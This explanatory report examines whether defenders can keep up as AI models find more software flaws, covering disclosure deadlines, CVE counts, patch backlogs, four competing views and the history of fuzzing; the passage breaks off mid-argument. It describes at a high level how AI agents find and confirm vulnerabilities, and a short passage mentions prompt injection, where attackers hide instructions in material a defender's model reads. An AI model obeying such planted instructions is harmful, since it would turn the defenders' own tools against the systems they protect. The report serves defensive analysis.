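# Can defenders keep pace when each new AI model finds more software flaws of kinds already patched?

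## How software flaws are found, repaired and exploited

A software vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in a program that lets an attacker do something the program should forbid, such as reading another person's messages or taking over the machine. Programmers tend to repeat the same kinds of mistakes. Security engineers sort them into classes, such as using memory after the program has released it or failing to check whether a user may delete a file. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue, names and numbers these classes.

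Finding software flaws used to be slow work for skilled people with a few automatic tools. In 2026, AI models took over much of that work. By mid-November, the public register of flaws had gained between 97,664 and 100,222 entries for the year, depending on who counted, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the surge to AI-assisted search. Attackers can use such models too. Whether the searching makes software safer depends on what many different people do after a flaw is found.

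### From mistake to finding

A flaw might start in a small open-source C library that opens image files. One volunteer maintains the library, and browsers, phones and chat programs include it. The volunteer adds support for a new image format but doesn't check the size that each file gives for its picture. When a file gives a false size, the program writes past the end of the buffer, the memory it had set aside. This is a memory-safety flaw, a kind that C and C++ permit and some newer languages largely prevent. The library still opens ordinary pictures correctly, so nobody notices the flaw, and it ends up in every product that includes the library.

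*Understanding CVD*, a guide from the CERT/CC coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, divides the rest of a flaw's life cycle into discovery, reporting, validation, remediation, public awareness and deployment. The people involved are a finder, a reporter, a vendor, sometimes a coordinator, and a deployer who installs the fix. One person can fill several of these roles, and "vendor" includes volunteers who don't sell their software.

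Software flaws are mostly found by people outside the company that makes the software. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) traced who found about 177,000 flaws that became public between January 2024 and October 2026. Individuals with no stated employer found 52.6% of them, outside organisations found 16.5%, and the vendor's own staff found 4.0%. No source names a finder for the rest. The vendors' true share is probably higher, because Mosk counted a find as internal only when there was explicit evidence. Many outsiders work for bug bounties, which are fees that large vendors pay for each valid report.

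Their older tools include static analysis, which examines code without running it, and fuzzing, which runs a program on many generated inputs and watches for failures. An AI agent works more like a person. It consists of a language model and a harness, the software that gives the model tools, runs its actions and checks the results. Mosk describes how this works with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave to selected defenders in April 2026 through Project Glasswing. The model starts with a short instruction and access to a program. It reads the code, forms a hypothesis about where the program might fail, tests it and writes a report. In the image library, it might notice that the picture's size comes from the file, suspect that nothing compares that size with the buffer, and run the program to find out. Agents can also use the older tools. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging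 Technology at Georgetown University, describes agents that set up a fuzzer, read its results and adjust the next run.

Memory-safety flaws suit this procedure because they are so easy to test for. A program that writes outside its buffer often crashes, and an automatic memory checker can catch the error even when it doesn't, so the model can confirm its guess without human help. Mosk lists other flaws that are also easy to confirm, including those that let a user run database commands through an input field. A missing permission check is harder to confirm because the program runs as coded, and only someone who knows how it should behave can tell that the result is wrong. Weak cryptography poses the same difficulty, as do race conditions, where the outcome depends on which of two operations finishes first.

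Memory errors are easy to confirm, which influences what developers ask their models to look for, so a list of AI findings will lean towards these errors whatever mix of flaws the code contains. Models can find other kinds of flaws too. Anthropic's public dashboard of disclosed flaws lists many buffer errors, but also a complete login bypass in the chat server Rocket.Chat and a flaw in the cryptography library wolfSSL that allowed attackers to forge certificates, the credentials websites use to prove their identity.

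A search that finds no flaws proves little about whether any remain. According to CSET, ruling out every exploitable state in an arbitrary program is an undecidable problem, meaning that no algorithm can settle the question for all programs. People can prove narrower things about particular programs, but for most large ones they can say only that the tools used so far have found no more flaws.

A model returns candidates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* defines as every distinct crash or hypothesis before triage, the sorting of real flaws from false alarms. Someone then has to reproduce each candidate and judge how serious it is. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidates. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of those and confirmed 94.2% as real. That percentage includes flaws that someone else had already reported and flaws that the maintainer will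 probably never fix, so it measures how often the models were right better than it measures how often they were useful.

People can quickly fall behind in checking the flaws an AI model finds. In an early case Anthropic describes, one researcher reproduced a flaw in the Firefox browser on a separate machine, two colleagues repeated the check, and the team filed a report with a patch the model had written. In that time, the model had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, then encouraged the team to send all its findings in bulk without checking each one first.

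### The private report and the 90-day clock

In coordinated disclosure, the person who found the image-library flaw reports it privately to the volunteer and withholds the details from the public for a set period, so that a fix can be ready before attackers read about the flaw. If the volunteer doesn't answer, or if many companies have to act together, a coordinator such as CERT/CC can step in.

Vendors customarily get 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder publishes the details. Google's team of flaw hunters, Project Zero (2019), used to let vendors choose the date, but found that many fixes took over six months and some never came. By July 2025, vendors had fixed 95.5% of 2,131 flaws within the team's deadline. The team allows seven days for flaws that attackers are already using.

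Project Zero gave two reasons for publishing flaws that were still unrepaired at its deadline. First, attackers regularly find the same flaws as defenders, so waiting is risky even while a flaw seems secret. Second, a published report gives attackers little, because turning it into a reliable attack takes a lot of further work. AI models strengthen the first reason by making a second discovery more likely, which favours a shorter wait. They weaken the second by reducing the work needed to build an attack, so publishing a flaw after a missed deadline does more harm.

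In November 2026 two of the most active finders shortened their waits before publishing flaws. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced that Project Zero would publish every flaw a flat 90 days after reporting it, with the wait falling to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and 30 days on 3 January 2028. The cuts are gradual because vendors had warned the team that a sudden one would expose users to unrepaired flaws and that some companies might stop trying to meet the deadline. Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) set out limits of 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting on 1 January 2027. The company reasoned that the old norms relied on repairs at human speed and rare rediscovery.

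The two policies differ on whether to withhold details after a fix is released. Project Zero used to withhold them for another 30 days while users installed the fix. Silvanovich dropped that delay because attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so secrecy only gives users a false sense of security. Under the new rule, if a vendor releases a fix on day 85, users have five days to install it before the details are published. Anthropic kept its delay but shortened it from 45 days to 30.

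### A public number

The flaw also gets a public identifier, called a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. An authorised issuer, often the vendor, typically reserves the number when it accepts the report and publishes the record when the flaw becomes public. The US National Vulnerability Database then adds a severity score, the class of mistake and the affected products. Since 15 April 2026 its staff have prioritised some records, starting with flaws that attackers are known to exploit, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026).

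CVE counts measure how many flaws are publicly disclosed, not how many exist or have been found. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), an issuer must withdraw a CVE number if nobody makes the flaw public, and a company that finds and repairs a flaw without telling anyone adds nothing to the count. The doubling of the count in 2026 is therefore good evidence that people are finding and publishing far more flaws, but no evidence that programs have become twice as bad.

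### Repair, release and attack

In an open-source project, the volunteer has to write the patch. Companies usually have paid engineers to patch their own code, which is a large part of why they repair flaws faster than open-source projects, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). A sound patch removes the underlying mistake on every path by which the program can reach it. CSET warns against "patching the exploit", an incomplete fix that blocks only the reported attack and leaves the cause in place.

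The patch first goes into the current development version of the library. Many people run older versions, so someone must also copy the fix back to those, which is called a backport. Each browser or phone maker then has to add the repaired library to its own product. Willis (2025), also of Project Zero, calls the delay before they do so the "upstream patch gap". Phone owners can't shorten this delay, and the flaw stays on their phones until they install the phone maker's update.

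The patch gap is the time between when outsiders can see a fix and when users have it. For open-source software, it can start before any official release, because anyone can compare the old code with the new and work out what problem the change was meant to fix. Project Zero treats a public change to the source code as roughly equivalent to disclosure, even when nobody has marked it as a security fix.

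An attacker might find the flaw years before the volunteer hears of it, during the 90 days, or by reading the patch. To do harm, they need an exploit, which is working code or input that uses the flaw to carry out an attack. A flaw exploited before a fix exists or before the public knows of it is called a zero-day. Defenders also write exploits, to check whether a fix works. Most flaws are never known to be attacked. In Mosk's data, about 1% were attacked within two or three months of publication, counting only attacks that somebody noticed and reported.

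### Five ways to find the same kind of flaw again

Suppose the volunteer repairs the image library in March, and in October a newer model reports another write past the end of a buffer. Saying that AI has again found a kind of flaw that people had already patched could then mean five different things.

The flaw may be the March flaw itself, still unpatched in an older version or in a phone maker's copy of the library. The fix already exists, but someone has to backport it, ship it or persuade users to leave the old version. The CVE Program forbids assigning a second number to the same flaw in a version that is no longer supported or in another product that shares the code. These unpatched copies can therefore expose many machines without adding to the yearly count.

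Alternatively, the March patch may have been incomplete. Project Zero recalls several cases where a first patch left part of the problem or introduced a new flaw, and its researchers worked with the vendor on another patch. Developers then need to fix the underlying cause and test the new patch along every route to it. Issuers may give the remaining flaw a new CVE number or keep the old one, so CVE counts include only some incomplete fixes as separate entries.

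A variant is a separate flaw with the same cause or code pattern, somewhere else in the program. The volunteer may have written the same unchecked copy for a second image format. The March patch was correct but didn't touch it. A search of the whole library for the pattern would have helped, ideally before the patch went public and revealed to everyone else what to look for. Anthropic's dashboard lists what looks like such a pair in the network analyser Wireshark, where one component leaves behind references to memory that is no longer valid in two places. Each flaw has its own CVE number, in keeping with the rule that flaws a developer can fix separately should have separate numbers.

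The faulty code may also be new. If the volunteer wrote it in August, no search in March could have found it, and searching old code more won't prevent the next flaw. Developers have to prevent new flaws while writing software, by using languages that rule out memory errors or by scanning each change before release, which AI models can do.

Finally, a flaw may have been in the code for ten years because neither people nor tools could recognise it. Mozilla found and repaired 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic, over ten times as many as in Firefox 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. Programmers are unlikely to have added so many new mistakes in two releases, so most of the 271 were presumably old, though a more thorough search might account for some of the difference. The remedy is to search the same code again whenever a stronger model arrives, before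 attackers have that model. Early access therefore helps defenders more with these flaws than with a missing backport, where everyone already knows what is wrong.

Public records seldom contain enough information to tell these cases apart. CSET writes that most flaws found each year are variants or instances of known patterns, a fair description that groups several of the five cases together. A CVE record normally gives the class of mistake, but a write past the end of a buffer belongs to the same class whether it is a leftover, the result of a bad repair or a mistake in new code. For closed-source products, Mosk notes, outsiders can't see when a flaw entered the code. For open-source software, they can check the change history to see when the faulty line first appeared, what the earlier patch altered and which versions received it.

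## Four views on whether defenders can keep up

When a newer model finds another flaw of a familiar kind, some security specialists conclude that defenders are fixing the last of the old flaws, while others conclude that far too many remain to fix. A third group cares more about who gets the newest model first. A fourth doubts that the number of flaws matters much, because attackers mostly get in by simpler routes. Many people hold more than one of these views. Anthropic has argued for large parts of three, and officials at one British agency defended two in the same autumn.

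### The flaws run out

In April 2026 Bobby Holley, the chief technology officer of Firefox, made the most hopeful case in Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. He says attackers have had the upper hand because a browser is too large for its makers to defend every part equally well, and an attacker needs only one opening. Companies like Mozilla therefore gave up on removing every exploitable flaw. They tried instead to make attacks so expensive that only attackers with almost unlimited budgets could buy a way in, and even they would hesitate to waste it on ordinary targets. Firefox runs each website in a sandbox, a walled-off process, so an attacker needs one flaw in the code that displays pages and another in the sandbox. Mozilla also adopted Rust, a language that prevents some very common kinds of mistake, but it couldn't stop everything to rewrite decades of C++.

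Holley thinks Mythos Preview is closing the gap between the flaws that machines can find and those that people can find. Fuzzers reach some parts of a program much better than others. Expert researchers find what fuzzers miss by reading the code and reasoning about it, but they are few and the work is slow. An attacker can put months of expert time into finding a single flaw, while Mozilla has to spread its experts across the whole browser. But Holley's team has found no category of flaw, however complex, that people can find and the model can't. If he is right, defenders can now find with little effort the flaws that would take an attacker months of work to find.

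Holley doesn't expect stronger models to reveal kinds of flaws that nobody had imagined. If they did, cheap searching wouldn't be enough. Firefox was designed in modules so that people could reason about whether each part was correct, and the model had found nothing that an elite researcher couldn't have found. He writes that the browser is complex but "not arbitrarily complex", so its defects are finite and defenders can find them all.

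Any program has a finite number of defects at a given moment, but Holley's argument depends on the stronger claim that developers can fix them all before adding many more. They have to repair flaws about as fast as the model finds them, and he says teams may need to put everything else aside to do so. New code also has to introduce flaws more slowly than developers fix the old ones. Holley worries in a footnote that as AI does more of the programming, code could outgrow human understanding, and its flaws could become more complex at least as fast as the search for them improves. He therefore wants browsers and operating systems to stay comprehensible to people.

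In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic's Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) expect a similar outcome. They recall that when companies first ran fuzzers on a large scale, people feared that attackers would use them to find more flaws. Attackers did, but fuzzing is now an essential part of defence. The researchers expect the same of language models, with developers using them to fix mistakes before new code ships. This would slow the arrival of new flaws, a subject Holley mostly leaves aside. They are more pessimistic than he is about the years in between, which they call "fraught", and they think attackers could have the advantage for a while if AI companies release models carelessly.

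On this view, repeated searches of the same code should find fewer and fewer serious flaws. A stronger model may still produce a burst of findings, like the 271 in Firefox 150, but later bursts should be smaller. Attacks on well-maintained programs should also become rarer and more expensive.

### Repair falls behind

Government officials responsible for large numbers of computers tend to be less optimistic. Miller (2026), in *Cyber experts warn AI is overwhelming their response to system flaws*, reported from the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas that August. Michael Duffy, the US government's acting chief information security officer, said that the backlog of unrepaired flaws was larger than ever. Jonathon Ellison of the UK government's cyber defence agency, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), blamed years of underinvestment. He also expects AI to eventually improve threat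 detection greatly, so he differs from Anthropic mainly in emphasis.

They worry that flaws will be found faster than they can be fixed. Anyone who can pay for more computing can search more code, but people still have to check reports, write fixes and install them. If a project receives 100 valid reports a month and repairs 60, its backlog grows by 40 a month. A better search tool makes the backlog grow faster, and attackers with similar tools can look for the same unrepaired flaws.

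Aggarwal and Singh argue in *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery* that the effect of a repair depends on how many flaws the software has. They work for HackerOne, which sells services for closing the gap between finding flaws and fixing them. They recall that the security writer Bruce Schneier asked about a decade ago whether software flaws are sparse or dense. Repairing one flaw removes a sixth of the total in a program with six, but almost none of it in a program with 6,000.

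Around the same time another security specialist, Dan Geer, borrowed a way of estimating the number from biologists. Someone catches 41 frogs in a pond, marks them and lets them go. A week later they catch 62 frogs, and six have marks. Roughly a tenth of the second catch has marks, so the 41 marked frogs are probably about a tenth of the pond, which gives an estimate of 424. Developers remove the flaws they find, so software needs a different formula. Suppose each search finds the same share of whatever flaws remain. If the first search finds n₁ flaws and an equally thorough second search finds n₂, the number at the start was

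N = n₁² / (n₁ − n₂)

A small percentage drop in the number of flaws found between the two searches therefore means that the program had many flaws to begin with. Aggarwal and Singh give two invented examples. One team of human testers finds 80 flaws and the next finds 60. The number fell by a quarter, so each team is finding a quarter of the flaws present, and the program began with 320. An AI system then finds 800 flaws on its first pass and 720 on its second, a drop of only a tenth, so the estimate rises to 8,000.

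With those numbers, 7,200 flaws remain after the first AI search, even if developers repair everything it found. If an attacker then comes across one of the original 8,000 at random, there is a nine-in-ten chance that it still works. Layers of defence also help less when each is likely to contain a usable flaw. Suppose an attacker has to get through five independent layers. The chance of getting through all five is one in 100,000 if each layer has a one-in-ten chance of containing a usable flaw, but about 59% if that chance is nine in ten.

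The formula wrongly treats all flaws as equally easy to find. An early search finds the easy ones, so the estimate covers only the flaws that the searcher could have reached. Aggarwal and Singh rely on this, because they think the larger stock was always there and people could reach only a small part of it. But they made up the catches, so their calculation shows what a dense program would look like, not that any real program is dense. Even with 8,000 flaws, fewer than 80 would remain after 44 such searches, each followed by a complete repair. Density therefore doesn't refute Holley, but it means his plan would require thousands of repairs instead of hundreds.

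Aggarwal and Singh doubt that most organisations could keep up by fixing flaws one at a time. They recommend treating a cluster of similar flaws as a design fault, so that developers change how they build the software and stop producing flaws of that kind.

AI might also speed up repairs. Carlini and colleagues recommend using models to sort reports, remove duplicates, draft patches and review new code. If that works well enough, the backlog could shrink even as the search for flaws gets faster.

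Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, gives a reason to think that good AI-written patches wouldn't be enough, which Martin (2026) describes in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. He argues that an attacker's tools get a clear signal, because an attack either works or fails, and a failed attack does the attacker little harm. A defender changes systems that people are using. A bad patch can cut off remote access and a bad firewall rule can halt part of a business, while often nothing clearly shows that a defensive step has worked. Somebody therefore has to weigh each step and take responsibility for it. Chismon wrote that to some company directors, a botched repair that takes down the computers would look much like an attack, except that "the board can’t shout at an attacker over the phone". His point is more about installing fixes and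 responding to intruders than about writing patches, so a better programming model wouldn't remove the difficulty.

Even if developers kept up, their users would still have to install the updates. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, has told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates for many products at once, according to The Record.

People who think repair will fall behind expect longer queues of confirmed flaws and longer waits for fixes. They would also expect more attacks through flaws that someone had already reported, or that a developer had fixed in an update users hadn't installed.

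### Whoever searches first

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders first, hoping to move them towards a "durable advantage". The reasoning is that a model with the same abilities will probably find many of the same flaws whoever runs it, so defenders who run it first can fix those flaws before attackers with a similar model can find and exploit them.

This makes the timing of a release more important than whether AI favours attack or defence in general. Carlini and colleagues think the advantage will go to whichever side gets the most out of the tools. They also advise defenders without early access to start with the models already available, partly because organisations take time to learn to use such tools and will need the practice when stronger ones arrive.

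A head start helps only to the extent that defenders can fix flaws and get the fixes installed before it ends. If a company gets a model six months early but takes four months to fix a flaw, and its customers take another four to update, the early access hasn't protected them. Someone who thinks repair is the bottleneck can therefore support early access and still expect little from it. Carlini and colleagues also want users to install security updates much sooner, because a published fix can reveal the flaw.

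The density argument raises another problem for early access. In the invented AI example, the second search still finds 720 flaws after developers have repaired all 800 from the first. An attacker who made that second search would find almost as many flaws as if no defender had searched before. Early access works best when the defender's search catches most of the flaws an attacker would find, which is more likely if flaws are sparse or if two runs of a model tend to find the same ones.

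Giving the largest vendors early access to a new model leaves out some defenders and does nothing directly for systems such as a hospital's old scanner. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) supports early access for the makers of browsers, operating systems and other widely used software. Models do best on code that resembles their training data, much of which comes from such programs. They are probably weakest on the software in factories, medical devices and regional banks. That gives these systems some protection from attackers who know little about them, but an attacker with experience in one of these fields could guide a model through code that Anthropic's own engineers don't know how to examine.

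If the outcome depends on who gets access to a new model first, attacks should stay rare in programs that defenders searched early, even after comparable models become widely available, and be more common in other software. Defenders would need a new head start with each generation, because other developers eventually release models of similar strength, including open-weight ones that anyone can run.

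### Flaw counts are a poor guide to safety

The remaining view focuses on attackers rather than code. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) argues that attackers don't need the newest flaw if an old password works. It was written by Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who in 2017 stopped WannaCry, a program that spread by itself between computers and locked their files for ransom. He points out that attackers had automated much of their work decades before language models. They take the cheapest route that works, and many routes don't need a software flaw. They can often buy a ready-made criminal service for less than it would cost to build something with AI.

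Hutchins thinks companies lose because they give too many accounts too much power and react too slowly. He cites figures from the security firm CrowdStrike that put the average time intruders took in 2025 to get from the first computer they entered to another one, or to a more powerful account, at 29 minutes. A company that needs 30 minutes to shut an intruder out would be too slow even if an AI system raised the alarm instantly. Limiting what each account can do makes the intruder's work harder from the start, even if the company doesn't know which flaw or password let the intruder in.

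Hutchins's claim in September 2026 that attacks automated with AI were still extremely rare is now out of date. Two months later, the NCSC published advice for organisations on attacks by AI agents, which it had seen rise markedly since September (*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, 2026). Hutchins's advice still holds, though. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses the attackers used, and said that ordinary good practice could prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

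The NCSC's statement covers only the attacks it saw, so it doesn't show how many flaws attackers ever use. The argument that most flaws stay unused relies on other figures, such as Mosk's finding that attackers were known to have used about 1%. That share might be low because, according to Aggarwal and Singh, many flaws can't do harm in the particular place where an organisation runs the software. They want organisations to check which findings an attacker could use instead of chasing every alert. They therefore accept much of this view, even though they think flaws are dense.

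But the basics include installing updates promptly, and a flood of new fixes makes that harder. The view also assumes that attackers will keep finding old passwords easier to use than new flaws. AI could change that by making it easier to turn a flaw into an attack. The NCSC also seems uneasy about relying on past experience. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quoted the agency's head, Richard Horne, warning that attackers could now discover and exploit long-tolerated vulnerabilities on a scale once unimaginable. In December the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) argued that the progress of frontier models changes the risks for every organisation.

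If Hutchins and the NCSC are right about the basics, the number of published flaws can double without successful attacks coming close to doubling. Most victims would probably be organisations that neglected well-known precautions, whatever flaws the latest model has found.

### What could tip the balance

*Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, an essay Bruce Schneier published on Schneier on Security in April 2026, leaves open whether attackers or defenders will win. By "instant software" he means programs that an AI writes on demand for one person or organisation, who may delete them after use. He deliberately takes an optimistic view of AI's progress and lists five unknowns that could decide who benefits.

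Whether defenders can keep up depends partly on how well models can find flaws in commercial programs whose source code is secret. The company that owns a program can give its model the source code, while outsiders usually have only the finished product. Schneier expects models will soon be able to find flaws using the finished product alone. Attackers could then search commercial software as well as open-source software, and the owner would lose much of its advantage.

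He also doesn't know how much better AI will get at writing secure code. When he wrote the essay, he thought AI-written programs were generally full of flaws, partly because the models had learned from insecure code. If models learned to write secure programs reliably, defenders would benefit enormously, because fewer new flaws would replace the ones they fixed. Tools that find flaws could help train such models.

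It is also unclear how quickly AI can produce dependable updates and how quickly customers can install them. Schneier suspects that fixing flaws will stay harder than finding them because it takes more testing and a wider understanding of the system. Customers might install updates sooner if they could first test each one on an AI-built copy of their network. But many older devices have no security team maintaining them, and some can't accept updates at all. For those, he suggests AI filters that block attacks before they reach the faulty program, which would be less valuable than a repair but better than nothing.

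The next item on his list covers how plentiful the flaws are, how hard the subtle ones are to find, and how well attackers cooperate. An attacker can spread the cost of finding one flaw over many victims. Defenders can match that only by sharing what they find. Otherwise, each of them has to pay for the same search. Instant software helps defenders because every program is different and outsiders seldom get a copy to study. That protection weakens if people keep the program for years or put it in a shared library.

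Finally, attackers may be able to turn the defenders' AI against them. In prompt injection, for instance, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. Schneier isn't sure that anyone will ever solve this problem. It matters more as defenders hand more work to AI, so an organisation that automated its repairs to clear a backlog could expose itself to a new kind of attack.

Even if all five go well for defenders, he expects attackers to turn to deceiving people and stealing their passwords. Hutchins would say attackers have already done so.

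### Where the views part

Some of the disagreement arises because people have different software in mind. Holley describes a browser with a dedicated security team, Duffy has a government's computers to look after, and Schneier worries about devices that nobody maintains. All of them could be right about their own case. Other disagreements would remain even for a single program:

- Does the supply of flaws run out? Holley expects searches of the same code to find less and less. Aggarwal and Singh expect a stock so large that the decline hardly shows. Fuzzing has a long enough history to test both expectations.
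- What does each new model find in code that older ones have already searched? Shrinking bursts would support Holley. Bursts that keep growing would mean that defenders need another head start with every generation.
- Why do repaired kinds of flaw return? More searching helps mainly with flaws that were in the code all along and that nobody had found.
- How good are the fixes that AI systems write? If developers can trust them, the case that repair must fall behind loses one of its main supports.
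- Can maintainers check and repair flaws as fast as people report them? Holley thinks a determined team can. Duffy sees the pile growing.
- Do fixes reach users before attackers can use them? Chismon's argument about live systems applies here even if every patch is perfect.
- Does giving defenders the strongest models first help? That depends on how long the head start lasts, how much they repair in that time and which software they search.
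- Have attacks increased, and did the attackers use newly found flaws? A rise driven mainly by stolen passwords and neglected updates would support Hutchins. One driven by flaws that AI had just discovered would count against him.

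## Does the supply of flaws run out? What fuzzing showed

People have run fuzzers for almost forty years, long enough to see what happens after a new tool finds the easy flaws. When the same tool searches a program repeatedly, it usually finds fewer new flaws over time, but discoveries across software as a whole haven't slowed because people keep adding new programs, new code and better tools.

### The waves of fuzzing

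Fuzzing began in the autumn of 1988 as a class project that Barton Miller set his graduate students at the University of Wisconsin. The crude method was to feed a program random input and see whether it crashed or hung. *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (Miller, Fredriksen and So, 1990) reported that the method could crash 25–33% of the utility programs on every version of Unix tested. People had generally assumed that these everyday tools were reliable.

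Five years later the group repeated the test. In *Fuzz Revisited*, Miller, Koski and colleagues found that every system they could compare had become noticeably more reliable, though failure rates were still significant. They couldn't crash any of the network services they tested. But when they simulated a computer that had run out of memory, they crashed almost half of the programs they tried, so programs that had become better at surviving one kind of test still did badly on another. The original tools could still find bugs in modern Ubuntu Linux decades later, as Trail of Bits described in *Fuzzing Like It's 1989* (2018).

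Random input rarely gets far into a program that expects a particular format. In the image library from earlier, random bytes would almost never look like a picture, so the library would reject them at once. AFL (American Fuzzy Lop), a free fuzzer released in 2013, addressed this by tracking which branches of the code each input reached. It starts with a sample file, such as a picture, and changes parts of it at random. If a changed file takes the program down a new branch, AFL keeps it and changes it further. Böhme and Cadar (2020) explain in *Fuzzing* that this feedback lets the fuzzer get gradually deeper into the code. Automatic checkers called sanitizers catch errors that don't cause a crash. People ran AFL on their own machines and reported the flaws they found separately, so nobody has a complete count of how many were found or fixed.

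In December 2016, Google's OSS-Fuzz project began running fuzzers continuously on open-source programs whose developers had signed up. According to Google's *OSS-Fuzz* (2017), after five months the service was processing 10 trillion test inputs a day and had found over 1,000 bugs in 47 projects, including 264 potential security flaws. LibreOffice alone had 33 security flaws. By August 2023, OSS-Fuzz had helped developers find and fix over 10,000 vulnerabilities and 36,000 bugs across 1,000 projects.

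By those totals, OSS-Fuzz found about 200 bugs a month in its first five months and about 470 a month over the next six years. The number of projects grew about twentyfold in that time, so the typical project must have been producing far fewer bugs a month than the first ones did. The most likely reason is that a project's old flaws are found soon after it joins, although the later projects may also have been smaller. Repairs seem to have kept up reasonably well, since OSS-Fuzz's own total is of bugs it helped to fix as well as find.

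### The kernel's public backlog

Repair went less smoothly in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Syzkaller, a coverage-guided fuzzer built for kernels, appeared in 2015. In 2017, a service called syzbot began running it continuously and emailing reports to the kernel's developers. Nogikh (2023), in *Syzbot*, gave the service's results after about six years: roughly 17,000 findings, 6,000 reports sent to the developers and more than 4,800 findings resolved. Many of the findings are ordinary bugs that an attacker couldn't use.

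Fuzzing keeps finding new bugs. By October 2025, the kernel-wide counters on syzbot's *rust subsystem* page showed 6,659 fixed bugs. Developers had therefore gone from fixing about 65 a month in the first six years to about 80 a month in the next two. The number of open reports also grew. In a June 2019 email, *Open syzbot reports by kernel subsystem*, a kernel developer complained of a "huge number" of them, about 500. By October 2025 there were 1,507. That growth is slow, about 13 reports a month on average, but syzbot closes some old reports automatically, so a report can leave the queue without anyone fixing the bug.

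Nogikh's figures also show that developers dealt with 39% of reports within 45 days when syzbot supplied both a way to reproduce the bug and the change that had apparently caused it, and 14% when it supplied neither. Of the reports they ever dealt with, they handled 72% within that time. Some developers complained that syzbot was adding to their overload or reporting shallow problems in code that nobody used. Others asked for certain parts of the kernel to be left alone. As a compromise, the syzbot team began to list such findings without emailing anyone about them, on a public website where attackers can read them without repeating the search.

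A fuzzer can also find more flaws after developers repair the ones it has already found. Nogikh notes that syzkaller does better when it doesn't run into a crash at the start, because an early crash stops it from reaching the code beyond it. It also goes deeper when someone writes a better description of how programs call the part of the kernel being tested. A steady rate of finds might come from new mistakes, or from old ones that the fuzzer couldn't previously reach.

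### Why the next flaw costs more than the last

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured how quickly the rate of finds declines. They ran two popular fuzzers, AFL and LibFuzzer, on almost three hundred open-source programs, using over four years of processor time. To simulate fleets two, four, eight or more times larger, they recorded when each find occurred and divided the times by the same number. This assumes that machines share everything instantly, which real machines don't, so real fleets would do worse.

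They found that a searcher needs twice as many machines to find the same flaws twice as fast. With 512 machines, LibFuzzer would take under a minute to produce the 166 crashes that took one machine almost six hours. But to find more flaws in the same time, the searcher has to multiply the number of machines again for each additional flaw, so a steady supply of new flaws needs exponentially growing computing power.

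The reason is that some flaws are much rarer than others, in the sense that fewer inputs trigger them. If pᵢ is the chance that one random input triggers flaw i, the number of flaws a simple fuzzer can expect to find with n inputs is

S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

Each term in the sum is the chance of having found one particular flaw. Suppose one input in a million triggers a program's easiest flaw, and each flaw after that is half as easy to trigger as the one before. A run of 512 million inputs will find about ten flaws. Another 512 million will find about one more, and finding the next ten would take roughly a thousand times as many inputs as the first run. Someone else with the same fuzzer can still find the first ten with 512 million inputs, because those flaws are just as easy for them to trigger.

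Real programs won't follow this halving exactly, and Böhme and Falk call their result an empirical law, not a theorem. It depends on a program having a few flaws that many inputs trigger and many flaws that very few inputs trigger. The law would fail if all the flaws were equally rare or if only one were left. Their measurements fitted the law closely in most of the programs, and in some the returns fell even faster.

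This is good news for a defender who has already fixed the flaws it has found. Böhme and Falk imagine that Google has fuzzed its software on 25,000 machines for a month and stopped finding anything. It then uses 2.5 million machines for another month, finds five critical flaws and fixes them. An attacker with the same fuzzer would then need 250 million machines to find five more in a month, and might find fewer even with that many. But before Google fixes the first five, the attacker could find them in a month with 2.5 million machines, or in half a month with 5 million.

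By the same arithmetic, Aggarwal and Singh's estimate from two searches can fall far short. In the invented program, the first run finds ten flaws and an equal second run finds one more. Their formula would give a total of about 11, even if the program had a hundred rarer flaws.

A fuzzer that has levelled off can also start making progress again. In Wireshark, 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight did. In libxml2, a library that reads XML files, coverage began to grow faster after a slow phase, and three months of fuzzing confirmed a second period of steady growth. Anyone who stopped fuzzing during the first phase would have had little reason to expect the second.

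Security researchers who discussed the result with Böhme and Falk thought a better fuzzer would usually help more than extra machines. One of them, Cornelius Aschermann, pointed out that how hard a flaw is to find isn't fixed. A fuzzer that uses the grammar of a file format can cover more code with a fraction of the computing. In the formula, a better tool raises many of the pᵢ at once, so flaws that would have taken years to reach can be found quickly. This fits the history of fuzzing, where new ways of choosing inputs made it possible to test code that random inputs seldom reached.

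### Does finding flaws use them up?

Security researchers were arguing about whether flaws run out well before OSS-Fuzz. In 2004, Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, questioned whether all the searching did any measurable good. When a researcher publishes a flaw and its fix, attackers learn about it too and go after people who haven't updated. If the researcher keeps quiet, perhaps nobody else will ever find it. Let C_pub be the harm from attacks after publication, C_priv the harm from secret attacks beforehand, and p_r the chance that an attacker rediscovers an unpublished flaw. Publishing reduces the expected harm only if

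p_r × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

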